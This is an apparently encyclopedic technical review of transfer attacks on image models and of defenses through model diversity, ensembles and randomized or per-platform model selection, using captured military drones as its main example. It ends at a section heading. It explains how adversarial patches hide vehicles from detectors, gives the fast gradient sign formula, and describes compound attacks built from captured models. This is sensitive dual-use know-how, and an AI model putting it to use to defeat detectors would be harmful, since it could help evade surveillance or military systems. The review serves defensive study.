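# Model diversity, ensembles and moving-target defenses against transfer attacks

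## Transfer attacks and the case for fielding different models

In a transfer attack, an attacker crafts an input on one machine-learning model and uses it to try to fool another. These attacks matter most where many machines do the same job with the same software. Suppose a military force flies a few hundred drones that all carry the same object detector, a program that finds and labels vehicles in camera images. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can study its detector, work out a pattern that hides a truck from it, and put that pattern on other trucks. Every drone still in the air has the same weakness. Model diversity is the proposal to field different models, so that a pattern that fools the captured drone's detector will often fail against the others. The benefit depends mainly on how often an attack built on one model works on another and how many models the enemy gets to study.

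### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a model get it wrong. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers showed as early as 2004 that such inputs could defeat simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed a patterned sheet of about 1189 by 841 millimeters and laid it on the roof of a car. They tested it from the air against YOLOv3, a widely used detection network. The sheet cut the network's "objectness" score, its confidence that a vehicle is present, to between about 20% and 34% of its usual level, although a person would still see a car. Strips placed around the car worked better than the roof sheet in digital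 simulation but worse outdoors, so a success rate measured on edited images may not hold in the field. Other patches change the detector's label for an object without hiding the object. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised uncrewed boats, cites an attack that made a detector label a car as a bus in over 90% of trials.

A test of this kind has to limit how much the attacker may change an input, because anyone can hide a car by throwing a tarpaulin over it. This limit is called the perturbation budget. For digital images, it is usually a cap on the change to each pixel. On the common brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets every pixel change by up to 8 steps, which is hard to see. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, allow 16 in their main benchmark. For a printed patch, the budget depends on size and on what a person could actually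 build. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, altered the surface and shape of vehicles and found that the more practical changes tended to work less well.

The attacker finds the right change by calculation. In training, a loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behavior) to make the loss smaller. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss larger. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that increases the error. The simplest attack of this type, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*,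 write as

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the loss, ∇ₓL the gradient and ε the budget. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so each pixel moves up or down by ε. With ε at 8, a pixel of brightness 120 becomes 128 or 112. Stronger methods take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull the image back inside the budget when a step overshoots. Woo and Lee made their sheet with a repeated search of this kind, which also penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce.

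### What the attacker has to know

The formula needs the model's weights. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the target, weights included. In a query attack the attacker cannot look inside the target but can submit inputs, watch the answers and adjust. NIST reports that recent query methods succeed with relatively few attempts, typically under 1,000. In a transfer attack, as Awad and colleagues define it, the attacker sends the target no queries at all. The attacker does all the work on a substitute model whose weights are at hand, and then uses the result against the target. (Usage varies. *ARMOR* (2026), which deals with car owners who put patches on their roofs to evade a traffic camera, files transfer attacks under "grey-box".)

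Query attacks work better against an online service than against a drone, because a person on the ground seldom sees what the drone has detected. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes white-box and query attacks as games in which the attacker reacts to the defender's choice of model, and transfer attacks as games in which each side chooses without seeing the other's move. A defender facing transfer attacks can therefore benefit from keeping its choice of model secret.

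The usual measure is the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks successful on the source model that also succeed on the target. In the boat study, for example, the attacker crafts a patch for the hull on two versions of one detector family, and the target is a detector of a different design that was not used in the crafting. A miss counts as a success only if the detector had found the boat before the patch was added. Otherwise, misses caused by bad weather would inflate the attacker's score.

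### The captured system

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, describe the problem for driver-assistance systems. A manufacturer installs the same factory-designed model in every car and leaves it there until the next software upgrade. An attacker can buy a car, extract the model from its memory and take as long as necessary to construct adversarial examples that will affect every car of that type. Song and colleagues call this the "advantage of time". Military equipment is exposed in a similar way because enemies can capture it. Comiter (2019), in a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, expected the loss and capture of AI-carrying equipment to be routine in future conflicts. The model will often be on board, because battlefield radio links are unlikely to carry enough data to run it from a distant data center.

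The captured-system threat model therefore assumes that the enemy holds at least one copy of the system with its weights, has time to study it, and knows in general how the defense works, including whether other platforms carry other models. The enemy lacks the weights of the models still in service and cannot query them. Assuming that the enemy knows how the defense works follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An attack that exploits such knowledge is called an adaptive attack. The assumption is reasonable because, as NIST notes, the field has a history of publishing defenses that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger ones.

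An enemy who captures one platform gains a white-box attack on every platform that runs the same model, but only a transfer attack on those that run different ones. The benefit of diversity is the difference between the two attacks' success rates. In Song and colleagues' tests on small images of digits, objects and road signs, attacks built on one model still misled newly trained models 7% to 17% of the time. At those rates, an attack that always fools the captured model would fool an average of 7 to 17 of 100 remaining platforms if their models differed from the captured one, compared with all 100 if they were identical.

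Other pairs of models are much less favorable to the defender, because models that differ in some parts can still share a weakness. *Beyond Crash* (2026), a study of hijacking self-driving cars with patches, considers a victim car whose model no longer matches the attacker's copy after a software update. The two models had different control stages but the same type of image-processing network. The attacker's patch scored 100% on one of the study's two success measures, and on the other it did about as well as when the attacker knew the victim's weights.

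A defender can also harden a single model, either instead of fielding different models or in addition. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them, is among the few methods that NIST regards as having held up. It raises robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, but usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. In *'What's in the box?!'*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) start from the view that nobody is close to eliminating adversarial examples, and propose deploying models so that breaking one does little harm to the others.

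### The argument against monoculture

The argument for diversity predates its use in machine learning. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, observed that manufacturers try to make every copy of a program identical, which means an attack script written on one machine is likely to work on thousands of others. They granted that identical machines behave consistently and are easier to debug and maintain, and proposed varying only what users never notice. To demonstrate this, they modified a compiler to add between 8 and 64 random bytes of padding to certain blocks of memory. The padding disrupted a known attack on a Linux printing program because the attack relied on exact distances in memory.

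*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the point publicly controversial by applying it to Microsoft Windows, which then ran on nearly all personal computers. Its argument rests on the difference between replication and diversification. A backup generator protects well against random breakdowns because two generators are unlikely to break down together, but a second computer with the same flaw does not protect against a worm, which will infect both. Only machines of different kinds limit such damage, much as planting several crops keeps a farmer from losing them all to one blight.

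An analyst quoted in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* replied that attackers target whatever is popular and would turn to the alternatives as those spread. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), Geer acknowledged that the opposite policy, embracing uniformity, is also coherent, because identical machines allow consistent risk management. He also saw no great rush to diversify. The hidden variation that Forrest and colleagues had suggested fared better. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recounts Microsoft's announcement that it would build code-scrambling into Windows Vista. Both objections to diversity also apply to a fleet of drones, since a uniform fleet is simpler to test and repair, and an enemy who meets several variants will try to capture and study each one.

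Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, apply the argument to machine learning. They point out that robustness scores for individual models cannot reveal a shared weakness. Two detectors may each fall to 60% of attacks, but those scores don't show whether the attacks are the same, which matters greatly for a fleet. They propose measuring the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break a given share of the models. If one or two inputs are enough, the group is a monoculture, even if its models look varied.

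The analogy with software is imperfect, because an adversarial example doesn't need an exact match to its target. The attack on the printing program needed an exact memory layout, so a few random bytes were enough to stop it. Separately trained models tend to learn overlapping boundaries between classes, so different weights alone do not guarantee that an attack on one model will fail on another.

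### Four ways to deploy different models

A moving-target defense keeps changing which model or configuration is in use. The idea took shape in network security at a US government summit in August 2009. The *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 CoChairs Report* from NITRD, the federal program for networking research, says that static systems give attackers time to plan and let them reuse an attack from one system to the next. A NITRD page describes the aim as making sure that "attacks only work once if at all". In 2010 NITRD's *Cybersecurity Game-Change Research and Development Recommendations* made moving targets one of three initial themes for federal research. The summit report divides the approach into a "space to move" and a "mechanism to move", and adds that identical spare parts provide no space because they would all share the same flaw. For machine learning, the space is a stock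 of models with different weaknesses, and the mechanism is the rule that decides which model runs where and when. Four such rules are commonly discussed.

| Form | What a platform runs | What the attacker knows and holds after one capture | What the attack must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several models, with one combined answer | Every member and the combining rule | Fool the combined answer |
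| Randomized selection | One model per input, drawn at random from a pool | The whole pool, but not the next draw | Fool as much of the pool as possible with one input |
| Per-platform variant | One fixed model, unlike those on other platforms | One variant, and the fact that others exist | Transfer to variants the attacker has never seen |
| Replacement after capture | A model issued after the loss | The retired model | Transfer to a model made or released later |

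*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a software forerunner of the model ensemble. The system runs several automatically diversified versions of a program on the same input and watches for divergence, so an attacker has to compromise all of them at once. An attacker facing an ensemble of models has a similar task, but may need to fool only enough members to swing an average or a vote. Each platform carries the full ensemble, so if the whole fleet shares one, capturing a single platform makes a white-box attack possible again. Any remaining protection then has to come from the difficulty of fooling the members together.

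Randomized selection hides only which model is drawn. Song and colleagues consider this a weak moving-target defense when the pool is small and the attacker knows which models are in it. The scheme they have in mind used 3 to 6 models, and an attacker might well find one input that misleads every model in a pool of that size.

If each platform carries its own variant of the model, an enemy who captures one platform does not get the weights used on the others. Abdelnabi and Fritz, who propose this form, test it against attackers of increasing strength. A "static" attacker does not know that variants exist. A "skilled" attacker knows, holds one model, and tries to craft inputs that transfer widely. An "oracle" attacker can hold several models and craft a single attack on all of them, known as a compound attack. This attacker becomes more realistic with each further loss of equipment. Abdelnabi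 and Fritz also assume that the attacker lacks the training data, which favors the defender. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* observes that training data typically comes from public sources, and Comiter expected armed forces to share a few expensive datasets among many systems, so that one theft could help an enemy against all of them.

Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest holding models in reserve and releasing them in stages when a model in service comes under frequent attack. Song and colleagues propose that each car train new models while its computer is idle, starting from randomly altered copies of the factory model. Their system then takes a majority vote among the new models, so it combines an ensemble with variants and replacement. The summit report distinguishes scheduled changes from changes that respond to an event. The choice is important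 for captured equipment because replacement in response to a capture works only if someone notices the loss. In his Belfer Center report, Comiter warns that the theft of a model may go undetected, and that an enemy may save the resulting attack for a situation of extreme importance. A fixed schedule does not depend on detecting the loss, but it commits the defender to regular retraining and testing even when no platform has gone missing.

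## Theory: why attacks transfer and what random choice can gain

Attacks often transfer between networks with entirely different weights, so the networks must share a weakness. Researchers have traced this weakness partly to the training data and partly to the geometry of the trained models. Both explanations suggest which differences between models are likely to stop an attack.

### Fragile features

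Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to features in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is clearly above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label. A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst change the perturbation budget allows. Many useful features are not robust. For example, a faint texture may reliably predict "cat" across thousands of photographs, yet point to the other class when each pixel's brightness changes by a few steps. Training optimizes only for accuracy, so the network learns the faint texture along with the ears and the tail.

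To test whether such features carry real information, they took training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different class. They then relabeled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. They trained a fresh network only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. They had picked the wrong classes at random, so a little of the score may come from visible features that happened to match the new labels. In a harder version, they always moved a given class to the same wrong class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. The small changes must therefore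 contain patterns that go with the class in ordinary photographs, because learning only the first network's quirks would not have helped the second network classify those photographs.

If separately trained networks learn the same fragile patterns, a change that reverses one of those patterns will mislead all the networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the harder set, which they had built with ResNet-50. The better a design learned from that set, the more often attacks built on ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same design. They also cite an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found them useless for training a good classifier. Since such perturbations exist, shared patterns cannot explain every adversarial example, but they seem to explain the ones that transfer.

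*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so the two kinds are less separate than the definitions suggest. On either view, the weakness comes from the data, so models that differ only in their starting weights, or even in their network design, will still tend to learn it. To avoid this, the defender would have to vary what the models learn from.

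### Overlapping attack regions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much two models' weaknesses overlap. For a given image, they looked for as many mutually perpendicular attack directions as possible, then counted how many also fooled a second model.

Geometry limits how many perpendicular directions can take an image over a model's boundary within a given budget. Suppose that moving the image along the gradient takes it over the boundary after one fifth of the budget. If the loss is roughly linear, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 1/5 will also reach the boundary within the budget. (The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.) The squares of the cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 25 of these directions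 can have a cosine of at least 1/5. In general, the limit is 1/α² for a minimum cosine of α. An attacker who doubles the budget therefore has up to four times as many independent directions to try, and a better chance that some of them also work on another model.

On handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of about 44 directions that fooled one fully connected network, and about 25 of them also fooled a second. For a pair of convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the averages were 15 and 2. The convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, but an attacker needs only one that works. Random combinations of the directions found on the first convolutional network still fooled the second 63% of the time.

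They also measured how far apart the boundaries lie, using Euclidean distance with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. In the direction of attack, one network's boundary lay on average 1.64 units from the image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63. Even then, an attacker would need only about 2.27 units to cross both boundaries, and the attacks in these tests used 5. An attacker who goes well past the first boundary will usually cross the second.

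However, transfer is not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Each was over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then marked every image by giving two central pixels the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A linear model cannot use this marker because neither pixel alone indicates the digit, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and classify every image correctly. After retraining, both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's attacks worked on the other. To fool both, the attacker had to combine the two perturbations in one image. The case is artificial, and they left open whether any real dataset behaves this way. But it shows that individually weak models can resist transfer if they rely on different evidence.

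### Why the angle between gradients matters

An attacker follows the gradient of the substitute model, so the damage to the target should depend on how closely the two models' gradients agree. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, make this exact for small changes. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the gradient of the substitute's loss at the same image. A small change δ raises the target's loss by about δ·g, which is the change in each pixel times the gradient at that pixel, summed over the image. The attacker does not know g. With a budget ε on the length of δ, the change that does most harm to the substitute is εĝ/‖ĝ‖, a step of length ε along ĝ. Applied to the target, it raises the loss by

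$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who had the target's weights would step along g instead and raise the loss by ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose the target misclassifies an image once its loss has risen by some fixed amount. With a cosine of 0.2, a transfer attack needs five times the budget of a white-box attack to cause that rise, so it succeeds with six times the white-box budget and fails with four. Real images differ in both the cosine and the required rise, so the transfer rate over many images falls between 0% and 100%. That rate depends heavily on how large a change the attacker can make, so a cosine of 0.2 does not mean that 20% of attacks transfer.

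Two unrelated gradients on a 784-pixel digit image would typically have a cosine of about 1/√784, or 0.036, in magnitude, so a transfer attack would need about 28 times the white-box budget, and even more on larger images. Attacks that transfer at modest budgets are therefore evidence that the gradients are related.

When the budget caps each pixel separately, as in the fast gradient sign method, the fraction of its effect that an attack keeps depends on where the two models' gradients agree in sign. Each pixel is weighted by the size of the target's gradient there, and the fraction is the share of the weight where the signs agree minus the share where they disagree. If the signs agree on 60% of the weight and disagree on 40%, the attack keeps 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its effect.

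Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that govern transfer. The first two, the alignment cos θ and the size ‖g‖ of the target's input gradients, appear in the formula, and ‖g‖ determines how much harm any attack can do. The third is the complexity of the substitute. A complex model's loss has many small peaks whose positions depend on the particular training set. An attack that follows the gradient may stop at one of these peaks, and the target, trained on other data, may have no peak there. A simpler model, or one whose training penalized large weights, has a loss that depends less on the training set, so attacks computed on it transfer more reliably.

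Their experiments agree with this analysis. They trained several types of classifier to tell 8s from 9s, using separate data for the substitutes and targets, and attacked the targets without querying them. When a substitute's gradients were better aligned with the target's, transfer attacks reduced the target's accuracy more, relative to white-box attacks. Simpler substitutes generally worked better, and a substitute trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as one trained on all of it. Tests on Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to a program, mostly gave the same results. Gradient sizes can be compared only between models of the same type, so a model with larger gradients than a model of another type is not necessarily easier to fool.

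A simple, heavily regularized model has smaller gradients and is harder to fool in service, but if an enemy captures it, it makes a better substitute for crafting attacks against the rest of the fleet. Fielding complex models does not fully solve this problem, because an enemy with suitable data can train a simpler substitute and craft attacks on that.

### Bounds on transfer

The first-order formula holds only near the original image. The ensemble-training paper *TRS* (2021) extends the analysis to larger changes by assuming that gradients vary slowly. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance between two inputs. A linear loss has β = 0, and a loss with sharp bends has a large β.

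The paper's upper bound concerns targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and a similar bound covers untargeted ones. For two β-smooth models F and G whose gradients never exceed length B, the probability that one attack succeeds on both is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to the attacker's chosen label on an unaltered input. S̄ is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. The bound holds only while the denominator is positive. The bound falls when the models are more accurate, when their gradients are smaller or less alike, and when β is smaller.

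Suppose, as an invented example, that the average losses add up to 0.2, ℓ_min is 4 and εB is 1. If βε² is 0.5, the bound is 13% for models with identical gradient directions and 11% for models with perpendicular ones. If βε² is 1.5, the bounds are 40% and 25%. At 2.3, the denominator is negative even for perpendicular gradients, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Dissimilar gradients lower the bound, but smoothness can affect it more.

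A matching lower bound shows that sufficiently similar gradients guarantee some transfer. If two models are accurate and smooth, and an attack usually works on the first, it succeeds on both with probability at least C − k√(1 − S), where S is the smallest cosine between their gradients and C and k are positive constants. The bound is weaker for rougher models because C shrinks and k grows.

Smoothness is needed because perpendicular gradients at the original image are weak evidence of how the models behave a short distance away. Suppose two models have zigzag boundaries along the same horizontal line, one sloping up at 45 degrees wherever the other slopes down at 45 degrees. Each gradient points straight across its own boundary, so the two models' gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. Yet the boundaries are never further apart than the height of a tooth, and a change slightly larger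 than that crosses both. In the *TRS* experiments, strong white-box attacks defeated an ensemble trained for gradient separation alone.

These bounds are hard to apply to a real detector. S̄ and β are worst cases over all inputs, but a developer can measure gradients only on a sample of images. Many standard networks also use units whose slope jumps, so strictly they have no finite β. The theorems are more useful for choosing which properties to aim for than for predicting a transfer rate.

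"Smooth" can also mean having a low Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes, and smoothing models in this sense can increase transfer. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) found that lowering the constant made each model more robust but made attacks transfer more often between the models of an ensemble. This is compatible with the *TRS* result because β measures a different property, which is 0 for a linear model however steep it is. A small β also isn't enough to ensure low transfer. It lowers the *TRS* upper bound but raises the lower bound, and the paper's guarantee of low transfer covers only smooth models whose gradients are also dissimilar. A defender who makes every model in a fleet less sensitive to input changes without making the models different from each other could lose through transfer part of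 the robustness each model gains.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, propose a stronger bound for models that share one network but put different filters in front of it. They state that, given smoothness and bounded gradients, an attack's chance of success on another filter is at most proportional to the square of the cosine. A cosine of 0.2 would then contribute a factor of only 0.04 to the bound. But their proof sketch does not justify the square, because the first-order expansion it starts from gives the cosine itself. The sketch also barely covers the curvature that makes zigzag boundaries a problem.

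The results so far concern an attack crafted on one model, but a compound attack can use a direction between several models' gradients. For two models with gradients of equal length, the best common direction is halfway between the gradients, and its cosine with each is √((1 + cos θ)/2), the same expression as in the upper bound. If the gradients are perpendicular, an attack that follows one of them has no first-order effect on the other model, but the halfway direction keeps 71% of the white-box effect on both. For m models with mutually perpendicular gradients, the best common direction keeps 1/√m of the effect on each, which is 45% for five models. An attacker who holds all five therefore needs only about 2.2 times the white-box budget to fool them together. Gradient separation gives much less protection against an attacker who has captured several variants than against one who has captured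 only one.

### Random choice as a game

We can analyze randomized selection as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses the probability that each model answers, the attacker chooses an input, and the attacker's payoff is the chance of a wrong answer. The attacker may know the models and their probabilities but not which model will answer next.

Suppose the pool contains m models. An attack crafted on any one of them always fools that model and fools each of the others with probability t. If the defender draws uniformly, the draw falls on the attacked model with probability 1/m and on some other model with probability (m − 1)/m. The attack therefore succeeds with probability

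$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot 1+\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot t=\frac{1+(m-1)t}{m}$$

With five models and a transfer rate of t = 0.2, the attack succeeds with probability (1 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = 0.36, whereas an attack on a single fixed model would always succeed.

| Models in the pool | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

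The probability can also be written as t + (1 − t)/m. Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the attacker's chance of success never falls below t. Ten models with t = 0.7 give less protection than two with t = 0.2. Uniform choice is the defender's best option here, because if one model answers more often than the others, the attacker will craft the attack on that one.

The example assumes that the attacker works on one model at a time. If a single input fools all m models, it succeeds whichever one the defender draws, so random choice has no benefit. With five models and t = 0.2, a compound attack beats the single-source attack even if its input has only a 0.4 probability of fooling each model. An enemy who captures one platform has the whole pool of models and can search for such an input. If a drone instead carries one fixed variant, different from the captured one, a single-source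 attack fools it only with probability t, which is 0.2 in the example.

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, analyze a more favorable case, in which the attacker obtains one model from a pool of M and the rest remain secret. The defender then has a 1 in M chance of drawing the exposed model. They also require that the secret models' boundaries differ substantially from the exposed model's, and that the attacker's budget be limited, since no defense works against unlimited changes to the input. They judge the first condition by how widely the models' weights are spread. This measure is doubtful because reordering the units inside a network changes its list of weights but none of its answers, so two networks can be far apart in their weights and have identical boundaries.

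In real pools, t varies from pair to pair. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) handles this by listing a finite set of known attacks and defenses and entering the result of each pairing in a table. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, then finds the best probabilities for both sides. In a finite game, the defender loses nothing by announcing the probabilities, as long as each draw stays secret. This fits the assumption that the enemy knows how the defense works. However, the solution provides no guarantee against attacks missing from the table, and a new compound attack may be one of them.

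### What the theorems on random classifiers prove

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study the broader question of whether a random mixture can beat every deterministic classifier, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same input. They analyze a game with two labels, in which the defender may use any classifier with a continuous score and the attacker may move each input by up to a fixed distance. The attacker also incurs a penalty, which depends on the share of inputs altered in one version of the game and on the average size of the change in the other.

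Their first theorem is that this game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies. Whatever classifier the defender picks, the attacker has a best attack on it, and the defender could then do better by switching classifiers. They conclude that an attack designed to work on any classifier can never be as good as one tailored to a particular classifier. That supports the idea behind model diversity, but the theorem does not give the size of the difference, which may be tiny in practice. The conclusion also assumes that each side has a best strategy, which the absence of an equilibrium does not establish.

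The second theorem says that any deterministic classifier can be improved by randomly mixing it with the classifier that responds best to the best attack on it. With suitable weights, the mixture has a strictly lower worst-case score than the original. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing in which an attacker can push 8 points across the boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which stops 5 of these attacks but exposes 4 new points, leaving 7 vulnerable. With a half-and-half random mixture, 2 of the old attacks always work, 6 work half the time, and 3 newly exposed points can also be attacked successfully half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

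The theorem depends on the attacker's penalty for altering an input. If that penalty is a tenth of what the attacker gains from an error, the guarantee covers only mixtures in which the original classifier gives more than 90% of the answers. The required share approaches 100% as the penalty approaches zero. The improvement is measured by the attacker's net payoff, errors minus penalties, rather than the error rate alone. The same paper notes that the game can have an equilibrium in fixed strategies when there is no penalty.

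Randomness has no inherent advantage when there are only two labels and the attacker faces no penalty for attacking. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove that for any random classifier in this setting, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. Let p(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "truck" for image x. If the image contains no truck, the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes this probability highest, say 0.36, and succeeds 36% of the time. Suppose a fixed rule instead answers "truck" whenever p(x) is above some threshold. The attacker can beat only thresholds below 0.36, so averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the attacker again succeeds 36% of the time. The same reasoning covers images that contain a truck. Since the fixed rules match the random classifier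 on average, at least one of them must do at least as well.

For a pool of equally likely models, p(x) is the share of models that answer "truck", so each fixed rule is a vote that requires a certain number of "truck" answers. Some such vote will therefore resist a free attack at least as well as drawing one model at random. The random draw still needs less computation, because it runs one model per image, while the vote runs all of them. In a related result, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to remove the randomness from classifiers that add random noise to their input, without losing performance.

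The penalty for attacking explains why the two sets of results differ. Suppose that a successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker, altering an image carries a penalty of 0.1, and an attack on the random classifier succeeds 36% of the time. The attacker then gains 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.26 on average. Against the fixed rules, the attacker knows in advance which attacks will work, makes only those, and gains 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.324 on average. Randomness helps by making the attacker waste effort on attacks that fail. This benefit is real where each attempt is expensive or risks exposure, but it is probably small for a printed sheet that stays on a truck roof for months, which costs little per image.

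Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides may randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that approximate equilibria exist if the loss is bounded and certain continuity conditions hold. In an approximate equilibrium, neither side can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its mixture. This extends the result for finite tables to infinite sets of classifiers and attacks, but the equilibrium need not favor the defender.

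A defender with a particular pool needs to know something narrower, namely whether a random draw from that pool beats its best member. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) deals with this problem. For two models and an attacker who knows both, the answer comes from sorting the images. On some, a single change fools both models, and a random draw does not help. On others, each model has a weakness but no single change exploits both, so an even draw halves the attacker's chance. On the rest, only one model is vulnerable or neither is. If η₁ and η₂ are the shares of images on which white-box attacks fool each model, and R is the share on which both are vulnerable but only to different changes, an even draw gives an error rate of

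$$\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2-R}{2}$$

This is lower than the better model's own rate only if R is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. Suppose white-box attacks fool each model on 60% of images, and on 40% of images both can be fooled, but not by the same change. The even draw is then wrong on 40% of images, compared with 60% for either model alone. If the second model is weaker and is fooled on 80%, the draw is wrong on 50%, and if it is fooled on every image, the draw is no better than the first model alone. Adding a weak model for variety can therefore cancel the benefit. R cannot be inferred from the transfer rate of single-source attacks, because an attack crafted on one model may fail on the other even when some other change would fool both.

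## Laboratory measurements: how far transfer falls as models differ more

The theory explains what governs transfer but can't predict the rate for a real pair of models, so researchers have to measure it. The most useful baseline for model diversity comes from ordinary models, which nobody has trained to resist each other's attacks.

### A new random seed

The easiest way to get a second model is to train the same network again on the same data from different random starting weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) did this with Inception-v3, an image classifier, and shuffled the order of the training examples. Attacks built on one copy still fooled the other, and the transfer rate rose as the allowed perturbation grew. Attacks on a file classifier also survived a change of random seed in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). *TREND* (2020)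 trained ten copies from ten seeds and tried attacks from each copy on the other nine. The number that transferred barely varied, so no seed produced an unusually safe copy. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, mattered more. Attacks built on models trained with plain gradient descent transferred well to models trained with Adam, a common alternative, but attacks in the other direction did not.

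In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) measured how well individual attacks transferred from one source network to 100 targets that differed from it only in their starting weights. All the networks were trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images and recorded the share of targets that each version fooled. This share had a standard deviation of only 0.02 among versions of the same image, compared with 0.18 across all versions of all images. Whether an attack transferred depended mostly on the image and very little on the perturbation.

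They argue that an attacker cannot know in advance whether a given attack will fool a given target, and that this rules out transfer attacks where failure would have serious consequences. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition would not accept a 20% chance of detection. However, their attack method stops just beyond the source model's boundary, where small differences between models matter most. A larger change to the image would probably transfer more reliably. The small variation within each digit also suggests that an attacker could train a few copies of the model and learn which images transfer well on average, even without knowing which targets the images will fail to fool.

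The benefit of retraining also depends on the task. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, drawing from ten retrained networks protected German traffic-sign classifiers less than classifiers of digits or small photographs, even against mild attacks. They found that the weights of the retrained sign classifiers were less spread out, although spread in the weights is an unreliable guide to differences in behavior. Repeated draws of the exposed model did not cause the weaker protection.

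### Different training data

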